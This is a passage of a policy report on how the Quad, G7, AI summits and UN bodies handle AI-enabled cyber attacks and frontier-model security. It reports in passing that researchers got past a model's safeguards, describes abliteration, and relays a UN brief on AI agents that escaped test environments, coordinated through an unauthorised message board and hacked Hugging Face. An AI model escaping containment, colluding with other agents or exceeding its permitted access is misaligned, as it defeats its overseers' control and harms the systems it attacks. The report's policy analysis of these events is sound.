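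Japan hosted a meeting of cyber officials from the four countries in Singapore on 13 October. According to the Japanese foreign ministry statement that IANS quotes, they "exchanged views" on strengthening the region's cyber capabilities and on defending against and deterring threats. 春夏冬 (2026), in *日米豪印と日米比、シンガポールでサイバー会合 同じ日に2つの枠組みで協議*, pointed out that the ministry named no new project, target or date for another meeting. The ministry also did not explain how the meeting related to the Senior Cyber Group.

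The lists of participants suggest that the group that met in Singapore was a different kind of body from the one that met in Tokyo in 2023. In Tokyo, India sent its national cyber security coordinator, Australia sent the home affairs official responsible for cyber and infrastructure security, and the United States and Japan sent deputy national security advisers. All four participants in Singapore came from foreign ministries. Diplomats can negotiate a text, but they do not run response teams and cannot get a power company to patch its systems.

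The foreign ministers' third meeting of the year, in Atlanta on 31 October, lasted about 40 minutes, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026). They said they intended to provide more than $85 million to expand access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, partly through a new Quad SI Accelerator. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which Australia, India and Japan use to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote. The ministers did not break the sum down by country or explain how they would distribute it (Jha, *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*, 2026).

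The money is for access, deployment and technical assistance. None of it is reserved for security, although every new system it pays for will need protecting. An official could reasonably argue that technical assistance should include securing those systems. On cyber security, the ministers referred to the Singapore meeting and pledged further support for a trusted and resilient environment.

### What the Manila announcement commits anyone to

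The leaders met in Manila on 17 November, and Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) lists cyber security among the four initiatives Trump presented there. In the *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Australia, the leaders acknowledge a rapid increase in cyber incidents in the region and announce enhanced Quad Cybersecurity Cooperation, through which they "plan to work together to achieve an open and secure cyberspace".

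That sentence does not oblige any member to do anything specific. It names no ministry, group of officials, sum of money or deadline, and it does not mention AI. Its verb is also weaker than those elsewhere in the release, where the leaders "commit to work together" on safe shipping routes and commit to strengthening cooperation against terrorism, but use only "plan to" for cyber security. The maritime item is far more specific and names the types of patrol aircraft that will fly in a joint exercise in 2027.

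The four governments do not appear to have published a detailed fact sheet like the one the foreign ministers published in May. Misri's briefing after the summit added little. IANS's *Outcomes of Manila summit demonstrate breadth of Quad agenda* (2026) reports only that the members would enhance cyber cooperation to address the scale of incidents.

The announcement is still useful as a mandate. Leaders have put cyber security back on the Quad's agenda after a year in which it almost disappeared, and the word "enhanced" implies existing cooperation to build on. An official in any of the four capitals can cite the sentence when asking to restart a particular task from 2022 or 2023. The secure channels between response teams are the obvious candidate, because the members have already accepted them in principle.

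### Pax Silica, the other group with all four members

Two days before the Manila summit, all four Quad members signed the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, another US-led group. The United States launched the group in December 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals to chips and data centres. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the other signatories as Britain, Israel, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, convened the Pax Silica meeting.

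Pax Silica has moved faster than the Quad. Within a year of its launch, its members had agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and their declaration set up five working groups. Officials can send proposals to these groups, whereas the Quad's leaders did not name a group to carry out their cyber announcement. Pax Silica also includes Britain, which gives it access to the AI Security Institute's expertise.

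But its purpose is narrower. The members want to protect what AI is made from and runs on, which is part of securing AI systems. If they counted model weights among the sensitive technologies, they could use the group to agree on how to protect them from theft. The group offers no similar basis for work on attacks that people carry out with AI. The Quad's older texts do provide one, because response teams deal with an intrusion whether or not the attacker used a model.

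The Quad is also becoming linked to Pax Silica, which its foreign ministers welcomed in May as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda" and praised again in Atlanta. Pax Silica is probably the better route for officials who want to secure chips or data centres, so the Quad's most distinctive cyber work is on incidents and response teams.

### Can four members share more than twenty?

The usual argument for the Quad is that four like-minded governments can share information they would not share with the whole G20. The argument has some merit, since unpatched flaws are easier to discuss without China present. The members can also act on what they learn. Lozinskaya notes that Japan passed a law in May 2025 allowing its police and armed forces to disable computers used in attacks, and that India has long experience of intrusions from both China and Pakistan.

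The Quad's record does not support the argument, though. In 2022, its members first planned to improve sharing between their response teams, but they have not announced a working channel since. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has many more members, including China, yet it has completed its incident-reporting format and its practices on AI. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the FSB agrees on methods and does not circulate secrets, but it suggests that permanent staff matter more than a small membership.

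Unlike the other three members, India also belongs to no military alliance. It buys Russian weapons and sits with Russia and China in the BRICS group of emerging economies. Australia and the United States exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes, and Japan is a US treaty ally. These three allies already have ways to share their most sensitive material without India, so they have little reason to share it through the Quad.

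India's non-alignment probably hinders joint accusations more than it hinders technical cooperation. A response team can share the details of a flaw and the traces an intruder leaves without saying who the intruder was. Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, reported that the ministers in Atlanta criticised economic coercion but did not name China. India may not have been the only reason, since Washington was preparing for talks with Beijing that autumn.

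Like-minded countries also had no guarantee of access to AI models. When the United States barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the ban applied to its Quad partners too. A partner without access to a model cannot test it or use it to find flaws in its own software.

The absence of China and Europe limits what the four Quad members could do with shared information. They can download an open Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 and test it without permission, but the Quad gives them no channel for asking its developer to strengthen the safeguards or delay the next release. The European Union, which can fine AI companies under its AI law, is not in the Quad and did not sign in San Francisco. A warning shared only among the four would also not reach most of the organisations that run the same software.

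The Quad's best example of information sharing is a maritime programme launched in 2022, through which its members give well over two dozen countries near-real-time radio data on ships, including vessels that have switched off their tracking signals. Lozinskaya proposes it as a model for cyber security. It works partly because much of the data is commercially available, so no government has to declassify it first. The closest equivalent in cyber security would be technical reports from companies and response teams, which India could receive on the same terms as the other three members.

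## What the G7 and the AI summits have done

The G7 has addressed frontier models and hacking more directly than the G20 or the Quad. Its leaders, digital ministers and cyber officials all took up the subject in 2026, but they mostly referred it to existing groups. The AI summits began in 2023 with a warning about cyber attacks, but by February 2026 they had dropped most of their security content while gaining many endorsers.

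### The Hiroshima code of conduct

G7 leaders adopted the Hiroshima code in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. It has 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Three of them concern cyber security: developers should test whether a model can help people find and exploit software flaws, protect its weights from outsiders and their own staff, and share information about incidents with each other and with governments.

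The OECD runs a reporting framework in which developers describe how they follow the code, and it publishes their reports without auditing them. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025. By October 2026, when the revised version came out, 31 had, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Officials can use the reports to compare how developers say they protect their model weights, but not to establish whether those protections work.

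G7 digital ministers welcomed the revised framework in Paris on 29 May 2026. They also stressed that AI systems must be secure, which the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) explains as guarding against misuse and vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports their most practical decision, which was for France to open discussions with the OECD and others on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

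The same ministers backed a "Vision on AI Openness", which supports access to open-weight models. They gave good reasons, including research and the wider spread of AI, but openness conflicts with security for any model that is good at hacking.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

On 12 June, three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the US Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users, including Americans. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

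At the opening dinner, delegates discussed a way around the ban, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who described exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. These partners would use the American models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Europeans were particularly interested because no European bank had yet received Mythos and the EU wanted to study it.

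The sources expected no G7 statement on the scheme, and the decision was Lutnick's, not the G7's. Ten days after the summit, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Diplomats had used the same phrase in Evian, but the first organisations to regain access were all based in the United States and approved by the federal government. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide.

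Foreign access to Mythos 5 still had to be negotiated. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with the US government to include international partners. Officials in allied countries who want a restricted model should therefore approach the Commerce Department and the developer directly. Britain got GPT-6.2 Astra for testing before its launch, but through OpenAI rather than through a G7 scheme.

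American policy also limits the time for such tests. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. AP reports that developers take part voluntarily. An allied institute that wanted to test a model alongside the Americans would probably have to finish within the same 30 days.

### What leaders agreed in Evian

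The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) discusses frontier models in part of one paragraph. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the risks and opportunities with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7 cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", though only "as appropriate", and encouraged cyber security agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups.

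That assigns the work to a named group, which the Quad's leaders did not do in November. But the assignment has no deadline, and the group works only on the financial system.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes another Evian commitment, to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems. The commitment's wording seems ideal as a mandate for a shared evaluation, but anyone relying on it should first check what the leaders were discussing, because it does not come from the growth statement and officials often use "algorithmic systems" for social media feeds.

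At a closed lunch on the last day of the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that the proposal led to nothing binding. The guests included heads of AI companies from every G7 country and one from India. Bitter takes the guest list as a sign that the other members do not want to depend on the United States, which had just shown how quickly it could cut them off.

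### The G7's cyber groups

Four G7 groups could deal with an AI security problem, and each belongs to a different part of government.

| Group | Who attends | Work that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital ministries | Supports the ministers who met in May and October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cyber security agencies | Minimum contents of a "bill of materials" for AI, May 2026 |
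| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Statement on AI and cyber risk, October 2025; the request from Evian |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries | How states should behave in cyberspace |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group has produced the most concrete document, a software bill of materials for AI systems. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product, so when somebody finds a flaw in one component, every organisation with the list can check whether it is exposed. Germany and Italy led the negotiation of the AI version, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes its purpose as identifying risks and vulnerabilities quickly. The list helps protect AI systems. Good lists also help defenders patch faster when a model finds flaws in other people's software, but they do not otherwise address that threat.

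The G7's financial group, the Cyber Expert Group, gave early but general advice. In a statement that Britain published in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the group encouraged authorities to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and address new cyber risks before they cause damage (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). G7 finance officials have since planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. These should be a better test of whether members can share information.

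### The chair's statement of 20 October

On 20 October France hosted an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on AI security and on protecting young people online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the item on young people, but only the G7 and the OECD discussed AI security. France issued the result as a chair's statement. 春夏冬 describes the statement, using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

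The French chair divided the risks from frontier models into two groups. One covers cyber security problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other covers deliberate misuse for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. These discussions addressed AI cybersecurity much more directly than anything in the G20's Chapel Hill texts.

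The chair recorded that G7 members need a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks and incidents that frontier models cause. Officials can cite this wording to support sharing both test findings and information about actual events. The wording appears not to specify what a report should contain, who should send it or how fast.

The statement presents a new high-level group as one option among several. The group would coordinate the four existing channels, particularly when a serious, fast-moving problem involves more than one of them. The Japanese headline calls it a specialist group, but nothing in the account suggests a panel of scientists or a laboratory. A coordinating group could still be valuable, because if a model broke into banks and power companies in the same week, the reports would reach the Cyber Expert Group and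 the Cybersecurity Working Group separately, and nobody would be responsible for combining them.

Canada had wanted a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts about the idea in September. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) also reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney thought a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Four weeks later the G7 was considering only a coordinating group, and the chair pointed to existing work by the OECD, standards organisations and the international network of AI institutes. The most likely explanation is American opposition to new bodies, which the White House had made clear before Chapel Hill.

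### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Unlike the G7, the AI summits can include China. The table shows how four governments responded to each main declaration and to the separate Paris Call of November 2026.

| Text | Endorsers | US | UK | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | No |
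| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries, plus companies | No | Yes | No | No |

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they named cyber security as an area of particular concern. This remains the clearest statement on AI and cyber security that both the United States and China have accepted at a summit. A smaller group of governments, not including China, also agreed with leading developers that states should help test models before and after release. The summit led to testing institutes in Britain and the United States, and to an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the scientist Yoshua Bengio and presented at later summits.

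The most useful security commitments came from companies at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to publish their plans for staying below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Zhipu AI, which later released GLM-5.3, was among them. The promise to protect weights does not stop a company from publishing them, but the promise on intolerable risk still applies to an open release. A government worried about the next GLM model could ask Zhipu what level of risk it defined as intolerable.

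Many of the companies had published their plans by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for its Astra models is the kind of threshold the companies had promised to set. The governments at the Seoul summit also agreed to connect their institutes in a network that still exists.

In the statement they signed in Paris, governments called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but they included little else about security and focused on inclusion, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Days later Britain, which had started the summits, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was by then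 doing most of its AI security work outside the summits.

### How 91 governments and organisations agreed

The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the signatories at India's summit. The figure of 91 signatories includes international organisations as well as countries. India's first list, which included the United States and China, had 88 names, made up of 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. More countries joined over the following days.

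The declaration is entirely voluntary, respects national sovereignty and commits its endorsers to very little. They agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI is the foundation of public trust, and they recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. They also took note of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge that it exists without promising to support it. The declaration contains no commitments on AI-enabled attacks, incident reports or model weights.

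The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI there. China could accept the declaration too, because it did not restrict open models or call for inspections. The companies, which had promised in Seoul to set limits on dangerous models, promised in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

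The Trusted AI Commons is the one item an official could build on. A benchmark for hacking ability would fit there, and an official could propose adding one without a new agreement among the 91. A government would have to pay for it and be careful about what it published, because a detailed hacking test can also help people train a model to hack.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Nine months after the New Delhi summit, French president Emmanuel Macron sought agreement on a more demanding text among a smaller group of states. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration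 draws on the work of both the G7 and the AI summits, citing the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the talks in Evian.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with cyber misuse among the priorities. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. No other text from these forums mandates shared evaluation as directly.

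They were more cautious about incidents. The heading commits them to information sharing and early warning systems, but in the text below it they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious ones, and speak of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". An official can use the heading to open a negotiation but should not expect partners to treat the mechanism as settled.

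Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. They committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment does not cover copies of published weights. The developers also acknowledged the risk of abliteration, which is editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no date for the common framework, names no body to run it and provides no penalty for ignoring it. The missing signatories are a larger weakness. The United States, Germany and Italy had not signed, so only four of the G7 countries had. No Chinese developer had signed, and neither had Google, although Hassabis had proposed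 an alliance in June.

The Paris Call remains open, so new signatures could still repair some of this. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027. The United States will chair the G7 that year, so a Canadian-style G7 board is unlikely. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, in Geneva, also in 2027. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU and was not on the first lists of signatories to the Paris Call, so both sides may find it an acceptable host. Governments that want cyber security back on the agenda should approach the Swiss organisers early.

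## What the United Nations has done on AI and on cyber security

The United Nations handles AI and cyber security in separate processes, and neither fully covers cyberattacks that use AI. A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. A permanent forum called the Global Mechanism deals with what states do to each other's networks. At its first full meeting, in July 2026, governments asked it not to duplicate the UN's talks on AI.

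The problem is clearest when the attacker is a state. Suppose an army uses a frontier model to break into another country's power grid. The panel cannot study the attack, because military uses of AI are outside its remit. Diplomats in the Global Mechanism can discuss the army's conduct, but many of them would want to leave questions about the model's safeguards and release to the AI talks, which also exclude military uses.

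The split between the UN's work on AI and on cyber security is largely an accident of timing. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that UN cyber talks grew out of disarmament diplomacy in the late 1990s, whereas most of the UN's AI forums appeared between 2023 and 2025. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, has led work in both areas, as chair of the Global Mechanism on cyber security and co-chair of the first Global Dialogue on AI.

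### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

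The members serve as individuals and do not represent governments. Two come from the United States and two from China, while Russia, India, Iran, Israel and the United Kingdom have one each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) devoted a two-page box in its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July to the hacking abilities of frontier models. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. With AI's help, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from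 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

Much of this evidence came from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which was using Anthropic's model. The panel reviews published evidence and does not test models itself. It also acknowledges in its report that government experts mainly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. The panel could therefore explain the results of a shared evaluation to governments that have no testers, but it could not run the evaluation itself.

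The panel also published a brief on AI agents in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The brief is probably the closest thing to an AI incident report that a UN body has produced. It appeared about two months after the event, far too late to help anyone respond, though soon enough to help developers avoid a repeat.

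None of the briefs the panel listed in July was about cyber attacks. But the panel also said it was ready to take on tasks from member states, so a government could request a brief on that subject before the first full report in 2027. The co-chairs do not make policy recommendations, because they think doing so would politicise the evidence. A brief could therefore establish what models can do, but governments would have to decide how to respond.

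### What the Geneva session said about security

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue's stated purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice so that AI can support development and narrow digital divides. That purpose does not mention security, although "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the session's four themes.

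Governments seemed less interested in that theme than most other groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that the consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' order is reasonable for a country without computing power or trained staff, but it leaves little time to discuss hacking. CADE's list of recurring themes from the co-chairs' summary includes digital divides, infrastructure, human rights and children, but not cyber attacks or incident reports.

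The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the General Assembly had explicitly excluded from the Dialogue. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term.

A more practical proposal came from a separate summit in Geneva that week, organised by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. Tanner and colleagues report that a research body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an initiative there to pool evaluation skills and benchmarks. The initiative covers foundation models in general, so somebody would have to propose hacking ability as a subject. Western institutes may be reluctant to join, but Chinese invitations to evaluate models jointly are rare.

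On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of frontier AI. France argued that these models spread dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which would bring them within the Council's remit. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Council's decisions can be binding, but the United States and China can each veto them. In the same period, the two countries made their narrow deal on AI incidents outside the UN.

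### The eleven norms

The UN's main text on cyber security dates from 2015, when experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in peacetime. The General Assembly then called on all member states to be guided by them. None of the norms mentions AI, but most would apply to an attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

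| What states should do | Where AI raises the issue |
|---|---|
| Cooperate to make technology more secure | Comparing tests of models' hacking ability |
| Weigh all the evidence after an incident | An attacker's use of a Chinese or American model does not show who the attacker was |
| Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts | AI agents attacking from rented servers |
| Exchange information on criminal and terrorist use | Reports from developers that notice misuse |
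| Respect human rights, including privacy | User conversations in an incident report |
| Not damage critical infrastructure | Military use of a model against a power grid |
| Protect their own critical infrastructure | Patching flaws faster as models find more of them |
| Answer requests for help from a state under attack | Lending access to a restricted model for defence |
| Protect supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools | Publication of weights |
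| Encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share remedies | The thousands of flaws that models have found |
| Not attack other countries' emergency response teams | AI systems that those teams use |

The norm on malicious tools would cause the most argument. A government could cite it against the release of an open model that builds exploits, such as GLM-5.3. China could answer that GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, and that nobody calls a programming language malicious just because criminals use it. The norm doesn't settle this dispute because it was written with software built for attack in mind.

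The norm on reporting flaws is easier to use. Governments could use it as the basis for an agreement on how quickly the owner of a model should tell a software maker about a flaw, and on when to warn other countries, without first having to accept a new principle.

### The Global Mechanism and the contact directory

A working group open to all UN members discussed these norms from 2021 until July 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) traces its debates. The group noted that AI could make attacks faster and better targeted, but it added no norm on the subject. Its most practical product was a directory in which each government can name a diplomatic and a technical contact for cyber incidents. More than a hundred governments have joined since it opened in May 2024. The directory has no special provision for AI, but governments can use it for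 AI-enabled attacks as they would for any other cyber incident.

The working group's last decision was to replace itself with the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls a permanent forum for state-led discussions. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July.

The Global Mechanism's mandate covers AI as a threat. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that staff prepared with AI tools and then checked, lists AI among the top concerns at the plenary. Countries including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws and lets less skilled attackers do more. The Mechanism has produced nothing else on AI so far.

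Members disagree on the main threat. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) that the Russian authorities see the greatest danger in the use of technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in internal affairs. UNIDIR's summary puts more weight on ransomware and critical infrastructure. Western governments resist the Russian description because under it a foreign news site can count as a threat.

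Procedural disputes also took up time. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all members, not just the chair, should approve who runs the working groups. Some states objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, which Canada, Norway and Italy raised as a problem at the plenary. Defenders say the rules allow such objections and that blocking some organisations keeps the talks from becoming politicised. But few governments have their own frontier-model testers, so the Mechanism needs outside experts more than most forums do.

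The best place to raise AI is in one of the Mechanism's two thematic groups, run by Australia and Egypt, which covers emerging threats and new technology affecting critical infrastructure. López has set up a pool of experts and circulated guiding questions for the groups in November. A government could nominate a tester from its AI security institute to the pool, or ask López to invite a member of the scientific panel. Either would give the cyber diplomats direct access to the AI evidence without a new mandate.

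### The cybercrime convention

The UN's only binding text on the subject is the Convention against Cybercrime. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. States can sign until 31 December 2026. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 states, including China and Russia, signed on the first day. The United States did not, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty.

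The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, which may not happen soon. In April 2026, Vietnam, which hosted the signing, became only the third state to ratify, according to WVR's *Vietnam submits instrument of Ratification for Hanoi Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). Once in force, the convention will create a 24-hour contact network like the one under the Budapest Convention, but potentially including China.

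The convention has no provisions on AI, but its offences do not depend on the attacker's tools. A person who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, or who hacks a developer to copy a model's weights, commits a crime under the convention. But the main offences require intent. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, apparently no person had told them to, so prosecutors would struggle to apply the convention to a similar case. The convention's ban on hacking tools covers only programs designed or adapted mainly for crime, so it does not apply to general-purpose models.

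Human rights groups object that the convention's provisions on police cooperation let governments request electronic evidence about many offences unrelated to hacking. An official who wants to share technical details of an attack would do better to use response teams, which do not need to build a criminal case.

### China's organisation and the BRICS texts

China has also created an AI body that does not report to the UN. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva session opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Guterres attended the ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

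The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil and Ethiopia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. None of the founders named in either article belongs to the G7. Members can also work with Washington, as Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier.

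WAICO has so far stated only a general aim on security. Its agreement calls for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but the ministry's account mentions no testing, incident reports or protection of model weights. The most definite offer is 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), which could improve security if some went to people who defend networks. WAICO could help more by giving its members a way to raise security problems with Chinese developers of open models. No Western-led group can provide this, and China has not proposed it.

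The BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, India and Brazil, issued a separate statement on AI governance at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. Their leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and defended national sovereignty and open-source cooperation. They said little about AI-enabled attacks. BRICS has a separate working group on cyber security, whose members cooperate on response and support the UN's cyber talks, so like the UN, it handles AI governance and cyber security separately. The Rio statement is still useful to an official who wants China or Russia to accept work in a UN body, since both endorsed the UN's role.

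### The arguments for and against using the UN

The first argument for the UN is that it includes countries no other forum reaches. The scientific panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main AI governance discussions. Tonga, whose 2023 ransomware attack came up at the July plenary, has no frontier AI developer and no seat in the G20, the G7 or the Quad, but it runs the same software as their members. The contact directory is the best example of the UN's value, because a country like Tonga can use it to find a responsible official in Beijing or Washington without belonging to an alliance.

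Critics of the UN's work on cyber security can point to the attack on Viasat, a satellite company whose network failed across parts of Europe an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure dated from 2015, and all the governments involved belonged to the working group that was discussing it. The group worked by consensus, so Russia could have blocked any finding against it.

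The UN is slow even when no government is accusing another. Governments negotiated the cybercrime convention for five years, and the eleven norms have not changed since 2015. Open AI models, meanwhile, trail the best closed ones at hacking by only months. The UN therefore suits work that does not go out of date quickly, such as keeping contacts current, training response teams and explaining test results to governments that cannot produce their own.

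The United Nations can sometimes act without consensus. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel over American opposition, which the G20 could not have done because it decides by consensus. But the Assembly cannot force an American company to hand over a model for testing, and in its first report the panel had to rely heavily on what developers had chosen to publish.

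## How to set up a shared evaluation of AI cyber capabilities

In a shared evaluation, two institutes might test the same model separately and exchange results, or several might work from a single plan. Either way, they have to agree on what the test is for, how to get the model, how to run the test and who may read the report. They can draw on the work of a network of government testing bodies. The network has run three joint exercises since 2024, and the third included hacking.

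### The network and its exercises

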